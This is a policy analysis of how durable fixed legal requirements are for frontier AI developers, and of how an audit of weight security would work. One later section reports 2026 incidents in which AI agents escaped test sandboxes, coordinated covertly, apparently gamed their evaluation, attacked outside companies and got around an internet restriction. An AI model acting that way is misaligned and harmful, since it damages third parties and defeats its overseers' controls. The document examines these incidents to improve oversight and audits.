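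The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1984, shows what can happen before an outdated rule is corrected. Since 1996 its main provision has made it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this now covers someone who shares a password with a partner or looks at social media at work against the employer's policy. Winter and Bullock blame the drafting, but the wording also caught more people as ordinary life moved online. Courts eventually narrowed the provision, but prosecutors had already charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or using an employer's network for personal reasons.

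Other broad laws have lasted much better. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and Winter and Bullock consider it a success. But American judges have had more than a century of cases to work out what it means. A regulator with six frontier developers to supervise won't get many cases, and each may take years to reach a judge.

Suppose the European Commission had told a developer in 2025 that its cybersecurity was "adequate". Attackers can now use AI models to find software flaws, so the same defences may no longer be good enough. The developer would still point to the earlier decision, and an official would have to reopen the question and explain what had changed. If nobody did, the principle would be as out of date as an old numerical threshold, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. France and Germany could see that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was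 out of date by comparing it with the latest models, but they couldn't have done that with a decision in the Commission's private correspondence with a company.

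## Which fixed requirements age slowest?

A 15-day deadline for reporting an accident will still mean the same thing in ten years, however AI models change, but a compute threshold may be out of date in two or three years. Lawmakers who want bright lines therefore need to know which requirements can keep the same wording for a long time.

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues took nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper and asked how specific a legal requirement for each could be before it became ineffective or needlessly burdensome. They call their method coarse and say they are quite unsure exactly where some of the practices belong.

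| Practice | How specific the law could be | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on models and sharing information | Quite specific | Officials know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies have settled habits, but nobody is sure how to fix many model flaws |
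| Labels for AI-generated material | Rather specific | Drafters can adapt standards from other fields |
| Security controls | In the middle | Details matter and some attacks are new, but national security experts know a lot |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Researchers disagree about what matters most |
| Model evaluations | Abstract | Testing is still more art than science |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
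| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Nobody knows all the risks that a dataset can pose |
| Scaling policies (company plans that tie safeguards to capabilities) | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are enough |

Requirements for handling ordinary software flaws are among the slowest to age because companies have long experience of paying outsiders to find such flaws. Companies specify which flaws they want reported, promise not to punish the finder, and let the finder publish after a set number of days, which pushes them to fix the flaw quickly. A legislature could copy these practices almost unchanged. Publishing a flaw in an AI model is riskier because the developer may not have a fix ready by the deadline.

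Evaluations rank low mainly because they depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives the model better tools or trains it a little further may find abilities that a plain test misses. The best approach differs between models, and the developer's staff usually know the most about it. Any single test procedure fixed in law would be wrong for some models from the start.

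### How the ranking has held up

Legislators have mostly followed this order. The American state laws set exact deadlines for reporting incidents but leave the content of safety plans open. This is only weak evidence that the ranking was right, because if CSIS is correct that the laws mirrored what companies already did, legislators could have written the same rules without considering how long they would last.

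Enforcement in Europe is a better test. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's first binding requests for information under the AI Act, sent on 29 August 2026. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks about compliance. Officials could check whether a summary existed by looking for it. The other set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission had to ask what developers were doing in these areas before it could judge whether they were doing enough.

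In incident reporting, the deadline ages much more slowly than the list of what must be reported. Both had a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A 72-hour deadline counted from the end of the attack would have passed on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Counted from OpenAI's discovery, the deadline would have been 23 July, which is workable. But someone listing reportable incidents in 2024 would have thought of stolen model weights, and might well have missed a developer's own test agents attacking another company.

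*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. That suggests the reports it had received were incomplete, although some incidents may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

The Fable 5 jailbreak supports the ranking's distinction between software flaws and model flaws. A fixed repair deadline may be reasonable for ordinary software, but Anthropic had to train a new filter to block this jailbreak.

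Labels have done less well than their ranking suggests. The AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). The Act doesn't specify a marking technique, but in June the Commission published a voluntary code that gives practical guidance and offers companies a set of EU icons (Mondaq, *Senaste nytt om AI-förordningen och ändringar genom digital omnibus*).

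An inspector can easily check whether an image carries a watermark when it leaves the company, but Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that watermarks often don't survive a user who wants to remove them. They also thought that officials should rely on principles and close oversight for labeling, to draw on companies' expertise, which is hard to reconcile with ranking labels near the specific end. Labels probably belong in the middle with security controls.

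Keeping scaling policies abstract has stopped them from going out of date, but it also lets developers drop commitments and still have a policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development but still had a scaling policy. A law that only required developers to have a scaling policy would have been as easy to obey after the change as before it.

### What makes a rule last

Two parts of the same rule can age at different speeds. American brokers must keep many of their records for three or six years. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed them to store these records electronically, but only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, which suited the optical discs of the time. The retention periods still make sense, but the storage requirement fitted modern computer systems so badly that in 2022 the agency let firms instead use a system that logs every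 change to a record.

A rule goes out of date when something it relies on changes. People may stop using the technique it specifies, or its unit of measurement may come to mean something else. Researchers may discover that the required measure never worked well. Or the measure may still be possible but no longer help. Each of these four failures suggests a test.

A rule about an organisation's conduct can outlast one about a technique, because a company will still have employees, accidents and records after it changes how it trains models. But such a rule can last a long time without being a bright line. The EU's code of practice asks developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. None of these depends on how models work. Yet the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*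 (2026) needs a legal analysis and a detailed checklist to explain what the duty means.

A fixed requirement ages more slowly if its unit keeps the same meaning. Hours and deaths keep theirs, and dollars of revenue or damage change slowly. With inflation at 3% a year, a $500 million threshold would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. What a dollar of computing buys changes much faster, because chips improve. The capability that a given number of FLOP produces changes faster still, because training methods improve even more quickly than chips.

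How quickly a fixed requirement ages can depend more on how mature the knowledge behind it is than on whether it specifies a technique. The US government adopted a 56-bit encryption standard in 1977, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that broke it in under three days. Its replacement, which allows 256-bit keys, was chosen through a long public competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. It became the standard in 2001 and is still in use. A drafter can write a technique into law if experts have spent years trying to break it, but few AI safety methods have had that much scrutiny.

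**Will compliance still help when models change?** A duty to publish a model's parameter count would pass the first three tests, because it concerns what a company does, it uses a stable unit, and everyone knows how to count parameters. But officials will learn less from the number as small models become more capable.

These tests predict how long a requirement will stay workable, but they are little help in judging how much safety it provides. Even the FRONTIER Act's registration form, which collects addresses and contacts, would pass all four.

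### Eight requirements compared

| Requirement | Organisation's conduct? | Unit | Mature knowledge? | Useful when models change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within a fixed time | Yes | Hours or days | Yes, from other industries | Yes | Lasts, if officials can update the list of incidents |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Days, for replies | Yes | Yes | Probably lasts longest |
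| Keep logs for a fixed time | Yes | Months or years | Mostly | While people can understand them | The period lasts, but what to log will change |
| Keep a working shutdown procedure | Mostly | Minutes | For ordinary servers | While the developer controls every copy | Lasts for hosted models, with regular drills |
| Publish a report before release | Yes | Days | Yes | Less if harm occurs before release | Lasts, but may cover less of the risk |
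| Give outside evaluators access | Yes | Days of access | Partly | Yes | The right of access lasts, but the tests don't |
| Meet a named benchmark score | No | Percentage of questions | No | Rarely for long | Often a year or two |
| Use a named training method | No | None | No | Doubtful | Worst of the eight |

Whistleblower protection ages slowest because an employee can report a danger that nobody foresaw when the law passed. Part of this duty can be made precise. Under the EU's general whistleblower directive, whoever receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted a dedicated channel for AI with similar deadlines and anonymous reporting, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The ban on retaliation is less of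 a bright line, because a company that dismisses a whistleblower will usually give another reason, and a court has to decide whether to believe it.

Logs are useful for a similar reason. The code warns that information about the causes of an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it. A fixed retention period guards against this whatever the incident turns out to be. However, Uuk writes that the Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. If a model's written reasoning stops showing how it reached a decision, investigators would learn little from it even if the developer kept every word for five years.

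A timed shutdown drill stops being a useful test once someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them, because other people then run copies that the developer can't reach. The same would be true if an agent copied itself to someone else's computer.

A requirement to publish before release will age well only if release remains the important moment. Under the EU's code, a developer has to confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. That deadline will stay clear, but the attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation. A law could extend the duty to a model's first use inside the company, though inspectors would find that date harder to establish than a public launch date.

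Some developers now support outside evaluation. Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators in September 2026, although Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had written much of what he wanted into law in August 2025. A statute could guarantee evaluators at least 20 working days with each new model and let them choose the tests. The minimum might need to rise as models take on longer tasks, but an outdated minimum would still be better than none.

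Requiring a specific training method would be the worst choice. Schuett and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers the raters prefer. It looked like an obvious safety measure in 2023. By the time they wrote, some developers were using AI systems to do the rating, and new research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might prevent misuse better. A rule requiring RLHF would have made developers keep using it and given them less reason to look for something better.

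### Ways of updating a rule

Lawmakers can't avoid short-lived requirements altogether. Any law limited to frontier developers, for example, needs a cutoff to identify them, usually a compute threshold. But lawmakers can make that cutoff easier to change.

EU legislators can let the Commission change details of a law through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the compute threshold as technology changes. The results so far are poor. The people who led the drafting of the code asked for action in July 2025. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. In October it published six outside studies on general-purpose models, including ways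 of classifying them (European Commission, 2025). An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In December 2026, 17 months after the request for action, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

Full legislation turned out to be faster. The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, the date given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. The likely reason is that legislators had a deadline. Duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August, and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The amendments postponed many of those duties by 16 months. (Leaving the detail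 to standards bodies can therefore delay a duty as well as keep it current.)

The Commission has to amend the compute threshold only "when necessary", so it has no deadline for deciding. Legislators could set one, as they did in the AI Act amendments for some unrelated delegated acts, which the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The code's drafters suggested reviewing its safety chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases.

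American agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and reply to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. A White House review can add several more months, and the finished rule normally doesn't take effect for another 30 to 60 days. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause, and Congress can shorten them or impose a deadline.

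The Commerce Department's list of controlled exports shows how a technical annex can work under this system. In October 2022 the department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using thresholds for a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed test, added a measure of processing power relative to the chip's size, and waived the usual 30-day wait. The correction took about a year, which is quick for a rule but still gave buyers time to stock up. Because the department controlled the whole technical definition, it could change what it measured as well as the thresholds.

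The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have given a state agency less freedom. From 2027 the agency could have reset the bill's compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed its $100 million cost requirement. If the agency had failed to act, the original compute thresholds would have stayed in force, which would have prevented a gap in the rules but also made it easy for officials to do nothing.

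A threshold tied to an index can change without a new debate over where to set it. In 2012, Congress exempted newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion from some audit requirements, and it told the Securities and Exchange Commission to adjust that limit for inflation every five years. The limit rose to $1.07 billion in 2017 and $1.235 billion in 2022. A revenue threshold for AI developers could work the same way.

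Congress can also write future changes into the original law. In 2020 it scheduled cuts in the production and import of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, from 10% below a baseline in 2022 to 85% below it in 2036. A schedule works when the legislature knows which way the number should move. A compute threshold could rise fivefold each year to keep pace with the largest training runs, or fall to a third each year to keep covering the same capability if training methods improve threefold a year. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would be 2.5 × 10^27 under the first schedule and 1.1 × 10^25 under the second. Legislators would first have to decide whether the law should cover the newest models or a fixed level of danger.

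An expiry date forces the legislature to revisit a law, but it can't guarantee a timely or thorough review. In 2015 Congress passed a law, set to expire after ten years, that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it temporarily. In an AI law, an expiry date is safer on a number than on the duty to report, and safer still if the old number stays in force until officials choose another.

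### The biosafety manual

American laboratories have used a manual of detailed biosafety prescriptions since 1984, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health published the first edition. New editions followed in 1988, 1993, 1999, 2007 and 2020. The manual is advisory, but laboratories should consider it when they write their biosafety plans under federal regulations on the most dangerous pathogens.

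All six editions have four levels of containment. At the first level, staff wash their hands and don't eat at the bench. The second adds precautions such as cabinets that contain splashes and airborne droplets. At the third, laboratories also need two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows in from the corridor. At the fourth, staff work in full-body suits with their own air supply or through gloves built into sealed cabinets. An inspector can check most of this by walking around the building.

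The biosafety requirements have lasted partly because the same doors and airflow controls help contain many different microbes, including ones discovered after the requirements were written. Early in 2020, the CDC advised laboratories to use Biosafety Level 2 for routine tests on samples that might contain the new coronavirus, and Level 3 for growing the virus. It had to decide which level suited each kind of work, but it didn't have to invent new containment measures.

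That decision takes judgement, and the manual leaves much of it to laboratories, which are supposed to assess the risk of the particular experiment as well as the microbe. An AI law could likewise fix the safeguards at each level and let officials assign models to levels. RAND's five security levels have a similar form.

The gaps between editions have grown from four years to 13, which suits a field where research on how germs spread goes back well over a century. AI developers went from GPT-2 to today's models in less time than it took to replace the fifth edition with the sixth. An AI manual would therefore need much more frequent revision, at least for safeguards that depend on what a model can do, though its requirements for locked server rooms could probably stay the same until the next edition.

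## How would an audit of a developer's information security work?

Bright-line rules should be easier to write for information security than for any other part of frontier AI oversight. Companies have protected valuable files from thieves for decades, and several organisations publish long lists of controls that an auditor can check. If specific rules fail here, they will probably also fail for dangerous-capability testing, where experts still disagree about the right protocol.

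A security audit compares what a company does with a list of security requirements. Some lists specify most of the details, and others leave them to the company.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each of its levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Update staff devices within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Update staff devices within seven days |
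| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Let no more than 20 people copy the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | Four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Eight independent layers of security |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2. They argued about details at SL3 and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislator could therefore copy much of the SL1 and SL2 lists into law with some confidence. But the SL2 controls aren't designed to stop insiders. One of the main controls that is, a cap on how many people can access the weights, was among the most disputed. Some experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others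 thought this unnecessary or impractical.

A precise control can also be hard to set at the right level. At SL3, a company can let researchers run any code on the weights if the server limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or under 10 gigabytes for a 1,000-gigabyte model. It also suggests allowing each approved researcher a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy the model. A hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or five months if the stolen copy stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

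An auditor could measure either limit exactly, but 50 accounts each taking out a gigabyte a month could remove 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the suggested total. Both limits are only illustrations, and whoever writes the rule would have to choose between them. The right limit also depends on the size of the model, and RAND warns that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

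Security levels work less well for ideas than for model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to training techniques and design know-how. It finds 44 ways of stealing them and proposes five more levels, but RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". An auditor can ask for a register of every copy of the weights, but no company could list everyone who remembers a useful training trick, and an employee could reveal it in a short conversation.

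### Who fills in the blanks?

The US government's main catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more than 1,000 entries, many with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, the entry on two-person approval requires it for certain actions but leaves the organisation to list them. A developer that listed only "deleting old backups" would have filled in the blank without protecting its weights from theft.

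An overlay is a document that adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system, often by filling in some of these blanks. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for companies that develop it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have drafted another for RAND's highest level. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, because they want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. (IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to get there.)

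Some of the draft's requirements are very specific. The secure areas can't have windows unless a safety code requires them, and two fully vetted people must be present at all times. Someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 if it is locked away. But Thiergart and colleagues mostly let companies choose which commands need a second approver, with an emphasis on operations involving the weights or their encryption keys. For any operation on the weights, though, at least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted staff.

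The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the secure areas. In the intelligence-agency rules it adapts, a government official does this. An exact building specification is less useful if the company that has to meet it also decides whether it has been met.

Under the security part of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company first says which attackers it intends to stop. The code then lists objectives, each with a measure. For example, to prevent unauthorised access to stored weights, companies should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. At least every six months, they should check which people and programs have permission to access the weights.

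However, a company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the Commission's AI Office. The 256-bit figure is therefore a default, and an official who finds weaker encryption has to read the company's explanation before deciding whether there is a breach. The code doesn't list two-person approval for copying weights.

The *Code of Practice* requires a developer that plans to publish its weights to apply the security measures until anyone can download the weights. It separately exempts models less capable than one that is already public. That exemption will cause more argument because someone has to compare the two models.

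Three other schemes matter because companies already pay auditors to check them:

- ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks and decides which controls it needs. It compares its choice with a reference list of 93 and explains any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.
- SOC 2 is an American type of report in which accountants examine a company's controls against general criteria, such as restricting access to authorised people. The company writes the controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months.
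- The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's scheme for its contractors. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and a contractor can't drop the ones it finds inconvenient. An assessor starts from 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement the contractor fails to meet.

| | Who chooses the controls? | What does the reader get? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | The authors, as suggestions | No official result |
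| EU code | Its drafters, but companies may substitute | The company's own report to the AI Office |
| ISO 27001 | The company, after assessing its risks | A certificate |
| SOC 2 | The company, to meet general criteria | An accountant's opinion and test results |
| CMMC Level 2 | The government | A score and a pass or fail |

CMMC is the most prescriptive of the schemes that auditors use, but many of its requirements aren't bright lines. One requires contractors to give each user the least access necessary, which takes judgement to apply. NIST's guide for assessors splits the 110 requirements into 320 smaller questions to make them easier to check. The American nursing-home list grew the same way, and the assessors could likewise end up with too much to cover.

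The blanks in a catalogue are easier for a regulator to handle. In April 2025 the Defense Department published its own values for the blanks in a newer edition of these requirements. An AI regulator could do the same with NIST's catalogue. It would have to choose perhaps a few dozen numbers and lists of actions, and could leave the rest of the text unchanged.

### From scope to report

When a regulator orders an audit of how a developer protects its weights, the auditor and the developer first have to agree on which systems, sites and dates it covers. This scope can matter more than any test, because a company could include the servers that answer customers' questions and leave out the research cluster where engineers keep spare copies of the same model. A law can prevent this by defining the scope as every system that holds a full copy of the weights. The auditor should then search the network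 for copies and compare the results with the developer's register.

For each control on the list, the auditor next finds out who operates it, how often, and what records it leaves. NIST's guidance describes three ways of collecting evidence, which are examining documents, interviewing people and testing the system. They aren't equally reliable. A written policy shows what managers intended, and employees choose what to capture in a screenshot, so it is better for the auditor to watch someone extract the records directly from the system.

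Auditors test a control's design by asking whether it would work if everyone followed it. Suppose the approval software lets an engineer with two accounts use one to request a copy and the other to approve it. The design is faulty even if nobody has ever done this, and the auditor can find the fault without looking at past requests.

In a test of operation, the auditor checks whether people and software followed the design throughout the period. The auditor selects some events from the year and looks for the required approvals. If one is missing, the auditor records an exception and asks what happened. For example, an engineer may have copied the weights at 3 a.m. to keep a service running and obtained the second approval later that morning. If the rule requires approval beforehand, this is a breach whatever the reason, although the regulator may decide not to fine the developer. Under a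 duty of reasonable care, the auditor would also have to decide whether the emergency justified copying the weights before the second approval.

How much the final report reveals depends on the type of audit. A SOC 2 report describes each test and its exceptions, and the accountant can still give a favourable opinion overall if the exceptions weren't serious enough. An ISO certificate gives little more than the standard, the dates and the scope. CMMC produces a total score, which could mislead a reader because a company could score 105 out of 110 and still have an unguarded copy of its model weights. RAND points out that a developer can't make up for weak protection against one kind of attack by spending more on protection against another, because a thief needs only one route to the weights.

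Under CMMC, a contractor that scores at least 88 points can get a temporary pass and 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, but it generally can't postpone those worth three or five points.

### Testing two-person approval

For two-person approval of copies, a bright-line rule might say:

Nobody may make a new stored copy of a covered model's weights unless two authorised employees other than the requester have approved that copy in advance.

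The rule applies to each "new stored copy" because servers load the weights constantly while running a model, and two people could not approve every load. RAND draws a similar line at SL3, where each deliberate copy of the full weights, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Changes to sensitive code also need at least two approvers, and the software must not have a "force" option that skips approval.

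Suppose the developer logged 2,000 copies and similar access events last year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds that all of them have both approvals. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is about

(1 − p)^25

To find how high p could plausibly be, the auditor sets this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113

So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 11%. With 2,000 events, this leaves room for up to 226 without proper approval. The limit falls as the sample grows, and a single exception raises it:

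| Events checked | Upper limit with no exceptions | Upper limit with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Samples of about 25 are common in business audits, where the purpose is to find out whether employees usually follow a procedure. This is reasonable for expense claims, because a few bad ones won't ruin the company, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once. If three of the 2,000 events lacked approval, a sample of 25 would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 about a 9% chance.

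Because the log and the approvals are both digital, the auditor can use a short program to compare all 2,000 events with their approvals and list every mismatch, instead of checking a sample. The auditor can run it again next quarter with almost no extra work. This method wouldn't work under a duty of reasonable care, because no program could determine from 2,000 records which copies were reasonable.

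### What the log leaves out

The log can match the approvals perfectly and still omit some copies, because an engineer with direct access to the disks might be able to copy the weights without using the approval software. The auditor therefore needs a second source that the same engineer can't edit, such as the storage system's own records or measurements of network traffic. A 1,000-gigabyte model is hard to move without leaving some trace in both.

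The auditor should also try to break the rule. With the developer's permission, a tester with an ordinary engineer's account can request a copy and try to complete it with one approval, then with none. Software that blocks one attempt should normally block the next identical one, so the auditor can learn more about an automated control from a few well-chosen attempts than from 60 past approvals. Someone still has to check that nobody switched the control off during the year.

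Checking that a second person approved each request won't show whether that person thought about it. If managers approve every request within five seconds, the company has complied with the rule, but a dishonest engineer will have no trouble getting approval. An auditor can report how long approvals took and how often anyone refused. A legislature could set a minimum time, but managers would then probably let the time run out without reviewing the request. Auditors can interview approvers to judge whether they take the job seriously, though auditors may disagree about the answer.

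### Does passing predict security?

Many companies have passed a security assessment and then lost data. In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Starting that November, hackers stole the details of about 40 million cards from its tills. The standard is fairly prescriptive, so the breach is evidence that detailed rules are not enough.

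But almost every large retailer has to meet the same standard, so most large retailers that hackers steal from will have passed. To learn whether passing helps, researchers would need to know how often hackers steal from similar companies that failed. Verizon, which investigates card thefts, reported in 2015 that none of the victims it had examined over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the theft. This might mean that the standard works when companies follow it all year, or that an investigator who already knows about a theft can nearly always find some broken rule.

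An attacker can also enter through something the audit didn't cover. RAND describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. A rule requiring updates within seven days would have prevented the breach if it had applied to that computer, but a rule limited to company devices would not have.

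US defence contracting shows that the result of a security assessment can depend heavily on who does it. For years contractors mostly assessed themselves against the 110 requirements now in CMMC Level 2. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined some of them and found faults including weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication. In January 2021 one company, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was −142. The company didn't correct its report until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

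Prosecutors choose egregious cases, so the MORSECORP case doesn't show how large the gap between a contractor's own score and an outside assessor's usually is. Still, the company and the consultant scored the same requirements and differed by 246 points. Specific rules made it easier to prove that the company's score was false, but they didn't prevent the company from reporting it for more than two years. The Defense Department created CMMC largely because it no longer trusted contractors' own assessments. Phase two of CMMC, which introduces outside assessment for many contracts, was due to start in November 2026.

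Britain's Cyber Essentials is a scheme of basic security controls that many small companies use. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection from malicious software. Some of the requirements are bright lines, such as a 14-day deadline for installing important security updates. The British government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

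The 92% figure may overstate the effect of certification, because careful companies are more likely to apply for it. Suppose, for illustration, that careful companies make one claim a year per 1,000 policies and careless ones make 20. If only careful companies get certified and the uncertified group is half careful and half careless, certified companies will make about 90% fewer claims even if certification has no effect. Certification probably does prevent some claims, since installing updates promptly closes flaws that many criminals use, but we can't tell how many from the published figure.

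Cyber Essentials is also designed for common, untargeted attacks, but an AI developer with valuable weights has to worry about criminals and governments that target it deliberately. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet achievable, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Even a perfect result in an audit against today's ordinary controls therefore can't show that a developer would withstand such an attack.

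Some controls don't work well enough even when a company implements them fully. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to screen all outside data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, but they admit that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that the screening software runs on every file, and the company would be in compliance even though a capable attacker could probably get around the software. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a box-ticking attitude, but Thiergart and colleagues also ask developers to invest in research on better screening.

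This is why the stricter lists include simulated attacks. At SL2, RAND wants an accredited outside organisation to try to break in before a company considers its system secure. At SL3, the company should hire an elite outside team and give it money, time and access to designs and code. At SL4, the company's own programme of simulated attacks should include attempts to extract the weights. A law could set a bright line by requiring such a test every year and specifying how many days it lasts, but deciding how serious the results are would still take judgement.

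### When AI agents left their test environments

Several incidents in 2026 were unplanned tests of developers' controls. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

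In late July Anthropic disclosed that two of its models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. One model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

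An audit would have had the best chance of catching Anthropic's failure. Auditors are good at finding settings that differ from what a company intended, because they can compare the two. If a test environment should have no outside connection, the auditor can try to make one. But companies create new test environments constantly, and an audit in March would have missed a mistake made in April. A better rule would require an automatic check before every evaluation and have the auditor confirm that the check works and that staff can't skip it.

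OpenAI's case involved several failures, and an audit would probably have caught some of them. An auditor could have put a harmless file in one agent's environment and checked whether another agent could read it. This test would have worked only if the auditor had tried the channel the agents later used. Monitoring would probably have been easier to check. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. If a rule had required an alert within an hour of any unapproved outside contact, an auditor could have made such a contact on purpose and timed the alert.

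The September failure would have been harder to find. OpenAI had a restriction in place and the agent got around it, so an auditor who tested only ordinary connections could have approved the control. To find the weakness beforehand, someone would have had to attack the restriction as persistently as the agent did.

No control audit would have settled whether OpenAI should run so many capable agents on hacking tasks, or shown in advance that hundreds of them would cooperate. These questions are about the model and the purpose of the experiment, and they probably have to remain matters of judgement.

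An audit could also have missed all of this by using the wrong list. RAND's levels are about protecting the weights from theft, but in these incidents the developers' systems endangered other people's systems. Thiergart and colleagues mention AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere, and they would confine experiments run by models to restricted environments. But their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at misbehaving models. The EU's *Code of Practice* does call for sandboxes, sealed environments for running a model, to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights to an outside computer. An auditor who tested those sandboxes would also have tested much of what failed in July, although the sandboxes were meant to address a different danger.

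### What developers have had audited

Frontier developers have already paid for a good deal of auditing. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and Google's cloud business had both. In January 2025 the audit firm Schellman certified Anthropic against ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

These audits mainly help customers judge whether a company will keep their data safe. OpenAI's SOC 2 report, for example, covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Some of the same controls also help protect model weights, such as strong logins and prompt software updates. But a company can meet the SOC 2 criteria without having two people approve each copy of a model, because the criteria don't mention it. Companies also usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so outsiders can't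 see which controls the auditors tested.

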